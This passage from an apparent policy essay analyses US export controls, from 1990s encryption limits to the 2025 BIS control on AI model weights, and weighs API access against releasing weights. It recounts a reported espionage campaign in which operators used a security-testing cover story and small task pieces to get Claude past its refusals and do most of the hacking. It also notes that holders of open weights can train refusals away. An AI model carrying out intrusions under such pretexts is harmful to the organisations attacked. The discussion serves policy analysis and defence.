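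It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption in the mid-1990s either, though no law stopped them, and the committee concluded that lack of interest and the controls were probably both to blame. Later evidence suggests that lack of interest mattered a good deal. According to Mozilla's figures for its Firefox browser, encrypted pages didn't reach half of all page loads until around the start of 2017, 17 years after the limit on key length was lifted. The controls may have delayed good default settings for the agencies' targets by several years, but most of the traffic would have been readable in those years anyway.

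The controls did little against a determined buyer. Major powers made their own encryption, and the committee said that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable for all practical purposes. Foreign banks could usually get licenses for strong American products, and other buyers could turn to non-American suppliers. The State Department once held up an American bank's export of encryption to its branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The controls mostly affected ordinary companies and people, such as the law firm in São Paulo, who would have been happy with whatever encryption came with the product.

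The controls also left many Americans with weak encryption. Far more of them used Netscape's free 40-bit browser than the stronger boxed version, because the free one was much easier to get. Microsoft was shipping Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one, though the committee expected that many wouldn't. Writing two versions of a program cost relatively little, but selling and supporting both cost a lot more. American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so many sold one weak version everywhere. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption within the United States, where no law restricted it.

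No one knows how much the controls cost American companies. The committee put the affected market at a few hundred million dollars a year at least, and said that its size was uncertain by a factor of more than 100. Foreign customers who never called an American vendor left no record of why. The committee found that companies were losing sales, and worried that foreign competitors would eventually fill the gap with products the US government knew much less about. It concluded that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong encryption. That seems right on its evidence, but the delay mainly affected people the agencies had no particular reason to watch.

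### FREAK and Logjam

The 512-bit limit on public keys did further damage after the controls ended. Servers built in the 1990s had to connect to foreign browsers with weak encryption, so they supported "export" settings. Nobody needed these settings after 2000, but a lot of software kept them.

In March 2015, researchers at Microsoft and INRIA announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the encryption methods it can use. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, could change the browser's request to ask for export encryption. A server that still supported export encryption would reply with a 512-bit public key. The browser hadn't asked for such a key and should have rejected it, but a bug caused many browsers, including ones on Apple and Android devices, to accept it. The attacker could then work out the private key by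 splitting a 155-digit number into its two prime factors.

In 1999, breaking an export-strength key took 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer about five months, according to Clayton. By 2015 it took around seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing power. Many servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break one key and read many connections. A University of Michigan team scanned the web and found that about 37 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export keys, including the NSA's public website.

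Logjam followed in May. It attacked a different method of agreeing on a key, Diffie-Hellman, in which both computers do calculations with a large public prime number. FREAK needed a bug in the browser, but Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so correctly written browsers were vulnerable too. Most of the attacker's work depends only on the prime. The researchers spent a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute each. They found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites still accepted export-strength Diffie-Hellman and that 82 percent of those used the same prime, so one week of preparation let them attack about 7 percent of the top million sites.

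Researchers demonstrated these attacks, but there is no well-known case of a criminal using either. An attacker also had to be able to change traffic between the user and the website. Some of the blame belongs to the people who left the old settings on for 15 years. But American companies had added those settings to comply with export rules, and in 2015 the settings exposed Americans with up-to-date browsers as well as foreigners.

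## Where did US rules draw the line between exporting an item and providing a service?

From December 1996, the Commerce Department defined "exporting" encryption software to include making it available to people outside the United States, as well as sending it abroad. Posting a program on an open website therefore counted as an export even before anyone abroad downloaded it.

In a 1996 executive order, President Clinton directed officials to control encryption software because of what it can do, rather than any information it contains, and not to treat it as "technology". The Export Administration Regulations normally don't cover published software and technology, but the Commerce Department kept control of encryption programs even when anyone could download them free. By contrast, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security set controls on AI model weights in 2025, it classified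 them as technology and exempted published ones.

The department also required Americans to get a license before giving a foreigner technical assistance, including training, if they intended to aid the development or manufacture abroad of encryption that would have needed a license if it came from the United States. A Boston cryptographer who flew to São Paulo to help a local company write a 128-bit email program would have needed a license even if she brought no files and worked only from published papers. A university lecture was safer, because under the regulations teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself prove that intent, even with foreigners in the room. The rule made it risky for a company like Hush, which relied on programmers outside the United States, to get help from American ones.

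Neither the posting rule, which concerned the transfer of code, nor the assistance rule, which concerned building encryption abroad, covered a foreigner who used encryption on a computer in the United States and took no copy away. For example, a Brazilian student with an account on a university computer in Boston could log in from home and encrypt a file on that computer without downloading the program. The State Department's older rules were broader, since they covered assistance in the use of anything on the Munitions List. A determined official might have applied them to the university, but no well-known case exists of one doing so. The gap mattered little to the government, because the student's file had to travel to Boston unencrypted, or with whatever weak encryption she had at home.

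### What BIS told cloud companies

By 2008 companies were renting out computing power over the internet, and someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether its rules applied to them. BIS answered in a letter dated January 13, 2009, that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the Export Administration Regulations do not cover the service (BIS, 2009). If the company also sends the customer a controlled program or an unpublished manual, that transfer is an ordinary export.

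The inquirer had also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer runs a calculation on an American machine and downloads the output. BIS answered that the provider normally doesn't, because the customer gets the main benefit. But its letter also said the customer can't be the "exporter", because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, which left no obvious exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) read the early opinions as making the user of the service responsible for compliance.

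BIS also said that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. This followed from its first answer, that the service was not subject to the regulations. The Treasury's sanctions still applied, and so did section 744.6 of the EAR. It required an American to get a license for any service that he knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so. The rule covered services that involved no controlled item, so a cloud company that shipped nothing would still need a license to knowingly help a customer design a nerve agent.

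The letter also dealt with an older condition that BIS had placed on exported computers. A company could send certain fast computers abroad without an individual license if it kept nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. The government was therefore already restricting remote use by making the restriction a condition of export. BIS confirmed that the condition still applied when the computer was in a cloud company's data center. But it dropped the condition as impractical for clouds that spread each job over many machines, where no one could tell which machine a particular customer was using.

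In an opinion dated January 11, 2011, BIS considered whether a cloud provider needs a deemed-export license for its own foreign staff. For example, a cloud company in Seattle may store an American manufacturer's controlled drawings, and one of the administrators who can open the files may be an engineer from India on a temporary visa. Showing him the drawings would normally be a deemed export. BIS concluded that the cloud company did not need a deemed-export license for such administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). Building on the 2009 letter, BIS reasoned that if the provider isn't the exporter of its customers' data, it isn't the deemed exporter either.

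The third opinion is the closest to the case of an AI model. In September 2014 an inquirer asked whether foreign governments could use encryption software through an online store whose customers run programs on the store's servers instead of downloading them. The software included strong products that many of those governments needed a license to obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that the governments could use it this way. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so the software doesn't leave the country and no license is needed.

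BIS applied the same reasoning to servers abroad. Without an individual license, a company could export certain encryption programs to a non-government operator in nearly any country so that the operator could set up such a store there. If government customers then used the programs on the operator's servers, BIS would not count that use as a second export. So by 2014 a foreign ministry could lawfully use a strong American encryption program that it could not lawfully receive without a license. The ministry would have had to show its messages to the company running the server, which would deter a ministry that needed to keep them secret.

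Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticized this approach as too literal. It gave the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and uses it just as he would a copy installed on his own computer, though only the installed copy counts as an export. The criticism is fair if a control is meant to keep foreigners from benefiting from a program. But the EAR define export as sending or releasing an item, and BIS had no obvious way to say that Photoshop had been sent when every copy was still in the United States.

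The line can be hard to see in practice. The National Law Review warned that some cloud services load software into the memory of the user's computer to run faster, perhaps without the user noticing, and that this counts as sending software. Hushmail's applet would have counted too. Instructions and advice to customers can also be exports of technology, and BIS noted in 2014 that technology might cross the border even when software didn't. An AI model's answers could likewise contain controlled information, which is a separate issue from whether the model itself has been exported.

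Advisory opinions are weak authority for a large industry to rely on. BIS wrote each one for a particular inquirer, and it warned the recipient of the 2009 letter that different facts might lead to different obligations. None of the three opinions concerned AI. Companies still had good reason to think that a foreigner's use of a model hosted in Virginia was outside the EAR, until the government took the position in June 2026 that giving a foreigner access to certain models was a release.

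### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The January 2025 entry applied to the "parameters" of an AI model trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that parameters meant any values learned in training, and that the count of operations included later rounds of training as well as the first. An operation is roughly one multiplication or addition. If a chip manages $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, then 25,000 of them need

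$$\frac{10^{26}}{25{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about three months. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was about double the training of the most advanced models then in existence.

BIS used training operations as a stand-in for ability because they are easy to count before anyone has tested the model. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, so the threshold would rise as published models improved. If someone released a model as good as closed models trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the entry would no longer cover closed models below that figure. A developer could decide for itself whether its model qualified or ask BIS to confirm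 it. The exemption avoided controlling a closed model when foreigners could download an equally good one. Critics of encryption controls in the 1990s had often complained that those rules restricted products foreigners could already get.

A closed model made by further training a published one came under the entry only if the extra training exceeded a limit, which Perkins Coie put at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A company that added $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to a published model trained with $10^{26}$ would have stayed below the limit.

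The entry also covered weights that had never been in the United States. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which gives it authority over things made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text in an online archive of AI laws, treats a foreign data center as a plant and the weights as its product. BIS would therefore have had authority over the weights if controlled chips made up a major part of the data center. The rule also covered versions fine-tuned or compressed abroad. The chips often fell under American law only through a similar rule, because factories in Taiwan made them using American designs and tools. American law could thus have covered Taiwanese-made chips in Brazil, and then the weights of a model trained there on those chips.

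The license requirement applied worldwide, and BIS would presume that it should refuse a license if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 favored countries and territories. The favored list included France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but not Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore or Switzerland. Headquarters mattered more than location, so the presumption also covered a Brazilian company's office in Paris.

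American companies and companies from the favored countries could use an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization to receive weights without an individual license in most of the world. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. An American developer could therefore have copied its weights to its own data center in São Paulo, as long as the data center met BIS's security conditions.

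Because weights counted as technology, showing them to a foreigner in the United States would normally have been a deemed export. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of American companies and of companies from the favored countries. An American developer's Indian engineers could therefore keep working on the model, but a visiting researcher from India might have needed a license.

### Storing weights abroad and training models for foreigners

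BIS took most of the security conditions for foreign storage from the standards for sensitive but unclassified government data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the data center every year. The server rooms had to be windowless, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

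Other conditions dealt with theft over the network. The operator had to keep weights on devices that held no other organization's data, set a maximum output rate for every connection through which someone could reach them, and enforce it. If data could flow out fast enough to carry off the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API. For the one-terabyte file, six months works out to

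$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}} \approx 63{,}000 \text{ bytes per second}$$

which is about 16 answers of 1,000 tokens each second. Any busy commercial service sends out more than that, so it would have had to use a narrow API. Most already did. The limit was more useful against an ordinary file connection, where a thief could copy the weights in a few hours. The operator also had to log the use of APIs and fine-tuning tools. These conditions would have taken effect in January 2026, a year after BIS published the rule.

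BIS also warned companies that rent out computing power. It added a "red flag", its term for a sign that a transaction may end in a violation, for companies that help train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the favored countries. The finished weights are a file that the customer might send home without a license, and BIS said that the provider might then have aided the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for any license needed or tell the customer to get one. In 2009 BIS had told providers that they didn't have to ask a customer's nationality, but in this one situation it now expected them to know where the customer's parent company was based.

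Training a model on rented chips was still a service, and the red flag did not forbid it. But BIS restricted it for companies that received chips under its new exceptions. A company in a favored country that bought advanced chips without an individual license had to certify that it would not, without permission, let customers from outside the favored countries rent them to train covered models. Data centers that BIS approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips were under a similar ban. BIS attached a condition about the service to the export of the machine, as it had with the fast computers that Cubans and Iranians could not use remotely.

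### Why BIS left API access alone

In the introduction to the rule, BIS listed continued remote access to models among the rule's benefits. It wrote that controlling where weights and large groups of chips are located would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions".

BIS wanted to control where model weights were kept partly because it feared theft or diversion. It thought both were more likely whenever advanced models left the United States, even if they went to a trusted company in an allied country. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to get controlled chips. BIS considered weights a greater risk than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. API customers never hold the weights, so selling more API access does not put more copies abroad.

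BIS also worried about doing too much harm to American companies and to foreigners with legitimate uses for AI. ECRA directed it to keep its controls narrow and protect American leadership in technology, and BIS acknowledged that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. If it had restricted API access too, a hospital in Brazil, for example, would have lost access to the most advanced models, and their developer would have lost a customer. Because the rule left remote access open, BIS could say that it largely preserved the benefits of AI while still controlling the most sensitive file, the model weights.

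In its conditions for approved data centers, BIS wrote that they could offer API access and rent out computing for inference, and that it would prohibit this only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources". The condition makes sense, because a customer refused by a data center in São Paulo could otherwise get the same answers from one in Virginia. It also shows that in January 2025 BIS had considered restricting remote access and had left open the option of doing so later.

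With open API access, it was up to the provider to notice and refuse a customer trying to make a weapon, which was BIS's own example of harm. BIS could rely on section 744.6 if the provider knew what the customer was doing, but such a customer has good reason to hide it.

### How the control ended

4E091 stayed in the regulations after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. An exporter who violated it was still breaking a published rule, though officials had been told not to enforce it, and a later official could in principle have changed that instruction. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release announcing the policy was legally a rule. If it was, Commerce would have had to submit it to Congress. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department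 of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12, 2026. 4E091 was still in place at that time, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House office that reviews regulations a final rule that, according to BIS's published plan, would repeal parts of the framework. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

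The rule of November 19, 2026 deleted 4E091 and most of the framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture chips and its worldwide authority over foreign-made advanced chips. The separate product rule for weights depended on 4E091, so the deletion left it with nothing to apply to.

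Closed weights are still subject to the EAR, which cover unpublished American technology even when it has no entry of its own. The weights are probably EAR99 now. An exporter still needs a license to send EAR99 items to most buyers in Cuba, Iran or North Korea, and to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that the government considers a risk. It also needs one if it knows that the recipient will use the items for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or that the recipient is a Chinese military intelligence agency. BIS can also require a particular company to get a license by sending it an is-informed letter. These rules depend on who the recipient is or what the exporter knows, so a developer that sold its weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai might not need a license.

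### Four transactions

Suppose an American developer has a closed model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, well above what anyone would need to match the best published model. The table shows how the January 2025 rule would have treated four ways of doing business with the software company in São Paulo if BIS had enforced it, and how they are treated after the deletion.

| Transaction | Do the weights leave the United States? | January 2025 rule | After November 19, 2026 |
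|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing the weights to the company | Yes | License needed, refusal presumed | No license in the ordinary case |
| Copying the weights to the developer's own São Paulo data center | Yes | No individual license if the site met the security conditions | No license in the ordinary case |
| Selling the company API access from Virginia | No | No new restriction | No license under the reasoning of the 2009 and 2014 opinions |
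| Training a model of the same size for the company in Virginia | Only if someone sends them out | License needed to send them, and the provider had to ask | No license for the weights in the ordinary case |

The second transaction is an export for the same reason as in a simpler case that Hogan Lovells describes, where a user in the United States saves a controlled file to a cloud server abroad. Since 2016, however, BIS has not counted sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, meets certain technical standards and is not deliberately stored in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. A developer could probably have kept an encrypted backup of its weights in Brazil on those terms. But running the model there, which is the usual reason to put weights in a foreign data center, would have required decrypting them.

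The treatment of the fourth transaction depends largely on what happens after training. If the São Paulo company leaves its new model in Virginia and uses it over the internet, the weights stay in the country. The company gets most of the value of owning a model but depends on the American provider to keep the service running. If the company had asked for the weights file instead, the January 2025 rule would have applied just as if the developer had emailed its own weights, even though the customer paid for the training and may have supplied all the data.

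### The European Union's definition of export

The European Union controls goods with both civilian and military uses under Regulation 2021/821. Its definition of export covers sending software or technology electronically outside the EU, and expressly includes making them available in electronic form to people there. This is close to the Commerce Department's 1996 language for encryption, but the EU applies it to all the software and technology on its control list. If a company in Munich puts a controlled design file in a shared folder and gives a colleague in São Paulo the password, it may have exported the file before the colleague opens it.

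It is less clear how this applies to a program that people use remotely. On a broad reading, a company makes a program available to anyone who can run it, which would cover the online store from the 2014 opinion. On a narrower reading, the user must be able to obtain the software itself. The regulation does not settle the matter, and national authorities in each member state issue most of the licenses. The narrower reading seems more natural for an AI model, because an API gives the customer answers but no access to the weights. Still, the EU text would give an official who wanted to control API access a better starting point than the US rules would.

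The EU also controls technical assistance, which covers instruction, advice and other technical services, including those provided electronically. A provider needs permission if it knows that the assistance relates to listed items meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Section 744.6 of the US rules is similar but does not require a listed item. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Munich company can usually show controlled technology to an Indian engineer working in its office without exporting anything.

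The EU had no entry for model weights when BIS created 4E091, so a French developer would have needed no EU license to send closed weights to an ordinary business customer in Switzerland. But if it had trained the model on enough advanced American-controlled chips to pass the threshold, BIS's rule would have required an American license. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial because Switzerland was not on the favored list.

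## What does keeping the weights at home achieve while foreigners can still use the model?

If BIS had enforced its January 2025 rule, the software company in São Paulo could have used an American model every day without having its weights. Whether that would have protected anything depends on what the company could do with the weights that it can't do through an API. With the weights, it could run the model without being monitored, change how the model behaves, build a new model from it, and keep using it after the developer or the American government wanted it to stop.

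Developers who keep their weights private prevent most of this without any help from BIS. 4E091 covered only closed models, so it applied to companies that had already decided not to release the weights their business depends on. The exemption for published weights would still have let any of them post the weights on a public website. An export control deserves credit for keeping weights at home only when the developer would otherwise have let them leave the country. 4E091 would mainly have blocked private deals with foreign companies and copies in data centers that BIS didn't trust.

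### What a provider can see and stop

A provider decrypts every prompt that reaches its servers, so it can look for signs of misuse, refuse a request, close an account and hand its records to the police. With a downloaded model, all of that falls to the user. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organization running GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released for anyone to download in June 2026, has to do its own logging and monitoring. Extortionists won't do this, though a hospital probably will.

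But the provider sees only what the customer shows it. Users can fake their location and hide their identity, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, and filters may miss a dangerous request inside an ordinary-looking one, such as a request for coding help.

Both problems came up in a case that Anthropic made public in November 2025. In mid-September, the company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with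 a handful.

The group's operators chose the targets and built a system that handed Claude the work in small pieces. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote the programs to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign to make important decisions. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

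Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation reached. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use.

Monitoring had one important benefit in this case. Because Anthropic had the group's requests on its own servers, it could work out which organizations the group had attacked and warn them. If the group had run Claude on its own machines, each victim would have had to detect the break-in itself, and nobody could have cut off the group's access to the model afterwards.

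But Anthropic noticed only after the group had broken into some of its targets. The company found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying, and closing an AI account does not remove a back door from a hacked network. The operators had used a cover story to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful work. Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, so the group had presumably got its accounts in some way that the company's checks missed. The company gave no start date for the campaign, so it is impossible to tell how long the group worked unnoticed, and a group that Anthropic never noticed would not appear in any report.

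All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that security firms often release to let others check their findings. It also had a commercial interest, since it presented the case partly as a reason for defenders to use AI. But it admitted that its product had helped spies break into government agencies, and that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to say that it had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

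Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. An index of malware research lists 37 numbered labels like GTG-1002 for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The number of labels suggests that monitoring regularly catches people, and that earlier account closures didn't deter others.

### Safeguards that the user can't remove

Developers protect a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by running separate programs that check prompts and answers. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away and doesn't need to run the separate programs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, concluded in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those hold up against clever prompts.

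An API customer can do neither of these things. To measure everything the leading American models could do, CAISI used versions with the checking programs turned off. The public versions run these programs, and a foreign customer cannot turn them off.

A customer can still try to persuade the model to do something it should refuse, as GTG-1002 did. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defenses more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping the weights at home therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, but a malicious user has to keep getting past safeguards that the provider can change at any time, and the provider can see the attempts. A user who had the weights would have to remove the safeguards only once, in private.

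Z.ai withheld and then published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, within a month. Z.ai had trained the model to find and exploit security flaws, and in August 2026 it decided to delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* called these controls temporary and contrasted them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting such flaws. Once Z.ai published the weights, it could no longer require anyone to register.

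### Closed networks and new models

Some work has to happen on computers with no outside connection. A submarine's crew can't send prompts to a remote server, and neither can an air-defense unit whose enemy is jamming its communications. An army may also want to keep its prompts from the provider. API access is worth very little to these users, so withholding the weights keeps the model from them.

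A government office that has a model's weights can examine the model without its maker watching. CAISI, an American office, downloaded GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, from the model-sharing website Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers without sending any requests to its maker, Z.ai. It queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs. CAISI's counterpart in Beijing could not examine a closed American model without the maker watching.

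The developer also keeps others from building directly on its work. Someone who has the weights of a good model can train it further on, say, Japanese text and call the result a new model, without training a large one from scratch. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that, according to the model's configuration files, Rakuten built it on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base.

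No foreign laboratory can do this with a closed American model. Holding the weights would also let a rival study how the model works. Without them, a rival can still learn a good deal from the model's answers through a technique called distillation, but it has to start with a model of its own.

The United States loses influence in exchange for this protection. An engineer in Singapore who can't build on an American model will build on another one. By mid-2026, the Chinese model family Qwen was the base for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the American bet on closed frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

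### Price, capacity and stopping the service

If a developer keeps its weights private, it and any cloud companies it works with decide what the model costs and how much each customer can use it. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so its developer has to compete with others selling the same model.

For a small user, the weights would be a poor bargain anyway. Suppose a hospital in Recife has a model read 2,000 patient records a day, at 5,000 tokens each, and write a 500-token summary of each one. That is 10 million tokens in and 1 million out. At the prices that CAISI listed in May 2026 for GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the hospital would pay

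$$10 \times \$0.75 + 1 \times \$4.50 = \$12$$

a day, or about $4,400 a year. A server with eight H200 chips, enough to hold a terabyte of weights, costs a few hundred thousand dollars. The provider could double its price and the hospital would still be better off without the file. It could also switch to another company's model, which limits what any one provider can charge. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model of about the same ability as GPT-5.4 mini, cost less on five of seven tests.

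Control over capacity seems more useful to the United States. A provider short of chips can serve American customers first or cap how many requests an account can make. But an API customer also gets to use the provider's chips. GTG-1002 ran several requests a second on Anthropic's computing capacity, and if it had only had the weights, it would have needed to find its own hardware. Open API access gives users in countries that can't lawfully buy the best American chips computing power that the weights alone would not.

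The provider can also stop the service, whereas nobody could disable the copies of PGP that had spread abroad. It can cut off one customer or a whole country. The government can also order a cutoff, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A customer who is cut off keeps the answers already received, including any code the model wrote, but gets no new ones.

At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. A São Paulo company that worries about this can move its work to a model it has downloaded. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers shop around,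 so this probably overstates the Chinese share of all use. Cost also explains part of that share. Still, the United States can cut off only customers who have stayed with American models, and each cutoff gives them a reason to leave.

### Five foreign users

Different users lose different things under an export control that covers only the weights. The table assumes that each user can open an account with an American provider, lawfully or under a false name.

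| Foreign user | What it can still do through the API | What it loses without the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Summarize records, draft letters | Using that model while patient records stay on its own machines |
| University | Use the model in teaching and research | Examining the inside of the model or retraining it for an experiment |
| AI laboratory | Compare its own models with the American one and learn from the answers | Starting a new model from the American weights |
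| Criminal group | Ask for help under a cover story until the provider notices | A copy without safeguards that nobody can switch off |
| Intelligence service | Use the model for work that reveals little, or risk exposure as GTG-1002 did | Secret use on a closed network, including during a war |

The control hardly affects the hospital unless its country's law forbids sending patient records abroad, in which case it needs a provider with a data center nearby or an open-weight model. The control affects the university more than it may seem to. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives false answers needs to look at the numbers inside it, and usually only the developer's staff can do that with the most capable closed models. She can study an open-weight model instead, and much of what she learns will probably apply to the closed models too.

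The AI laboratory cannot start from American weights, which would save it a great deal of time. The intelligence service loses what it wants most, a very capable model that it can use without another country watching. So the control has little effect on ordinary users and falls mainly on the users who worry American officials. The encryption controls of the 1990s, by contrast, fell mainly on ordinary users like the São Paulo law firm, which had to make do with 40-bit keys while major powers made their own encryption.

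But the laboratory and the intelligence service also have the best alternatives. The laboratory can build on Qwen or DeepSeek, or rent chips and train its own model. The intelligence service can run an open-weight model or try to steal a closed one. A criminal group may lack the skill or hardware to do much with a large model's weights, so for now the API may suit it better. A skilled group can also do without an American provider.

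### The case for a gatekeeper

BIS hoped to let people everywhere use American models while keeping the models themselves under control. Officials in the 1990s couldn't do this with encryption. They could either let the São Paulo law firm have the strong program permanently or refuse it. The Lotus arrangement was a compromise, but it weakened the protection the product was meant to provide. An AI provider can control the use of its model without weakening it, because customers already send it their prompts.

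A provider that keeps the weights can also treat users differently. It can let a known security company use a model to search for flaws while refusing the same request from an account opened an hour ago with a prepaid card. It can correct mistakes too. When Anthropic improved its classifiers after GTG-1002, the new checks could apply to everyone's later requests, but someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 can run that version forever. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking ability of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

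This arrangement depends on private companies policing their users well, even though they lose a customer with every account they close. They also do this with little outside checking. In GTG-1002's case, nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed what the group was doing across all its targets, and nobody outside has verified how well the company did. The arrangement still seems better than having no gatekeeper, but the limited outside checking makes the benefit of a weight control hard to measure.

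### Theft

A license requirement stops people who would otherwise have sent the weights lawfully, but it doesn't stop thieves, who don't apply for licenses. Stealing a company's model was already a crime before 4E091, under trade secret and computer intrusion laws. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets, alleging that he had copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. If he had taken weights and sent them to China in 2025, an enforced 4E091 would have allowed another charge, but it would not have made the copying any harder. The rule would have mattered even less to a hacker employed by a foreign government, who is unlikely ever to be tried in the United States.

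BIS tried to make theft harder abroad with conditions on guards, staff vetting and output rates, which would have made a data center in São Paulo much harder to steal from. But 4E091 was an item control, so those conditions did not apply to weights that stayed on the developer's servers in Virginia. Lax security there would not have broken any export rule. The rule could reduce the number of places from which someone could steal the weights, which has some value, but it did not make the original copy any safer.

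Once a thief has the weights, the developer loses all the advantages of having kept them and can't recall the copy. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

Theft also matters more for model weights than it did for encryption programs. A few stray copies of PGP abroad made little difference to the American agencies, but a foreign intelligence service with enough chips can run a single stolen copy of a model for its entire staff. A control on weights can therefore fail because of one theft, even if every exporter obeys it.

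### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Keeping an American model's weights at home denies foreigners only what they can't get elsewhere. BIS accepted this in 2025 when it exempted closed models no better than the best published one. The control's value therefore depends on how far published models lag behind closed ones.

CAISI estimates the lag by giving many models the same sets of tasks. It borrows a method from school testing, in which each model $i$ gets an ability score $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ gets a difficulty score $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

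$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

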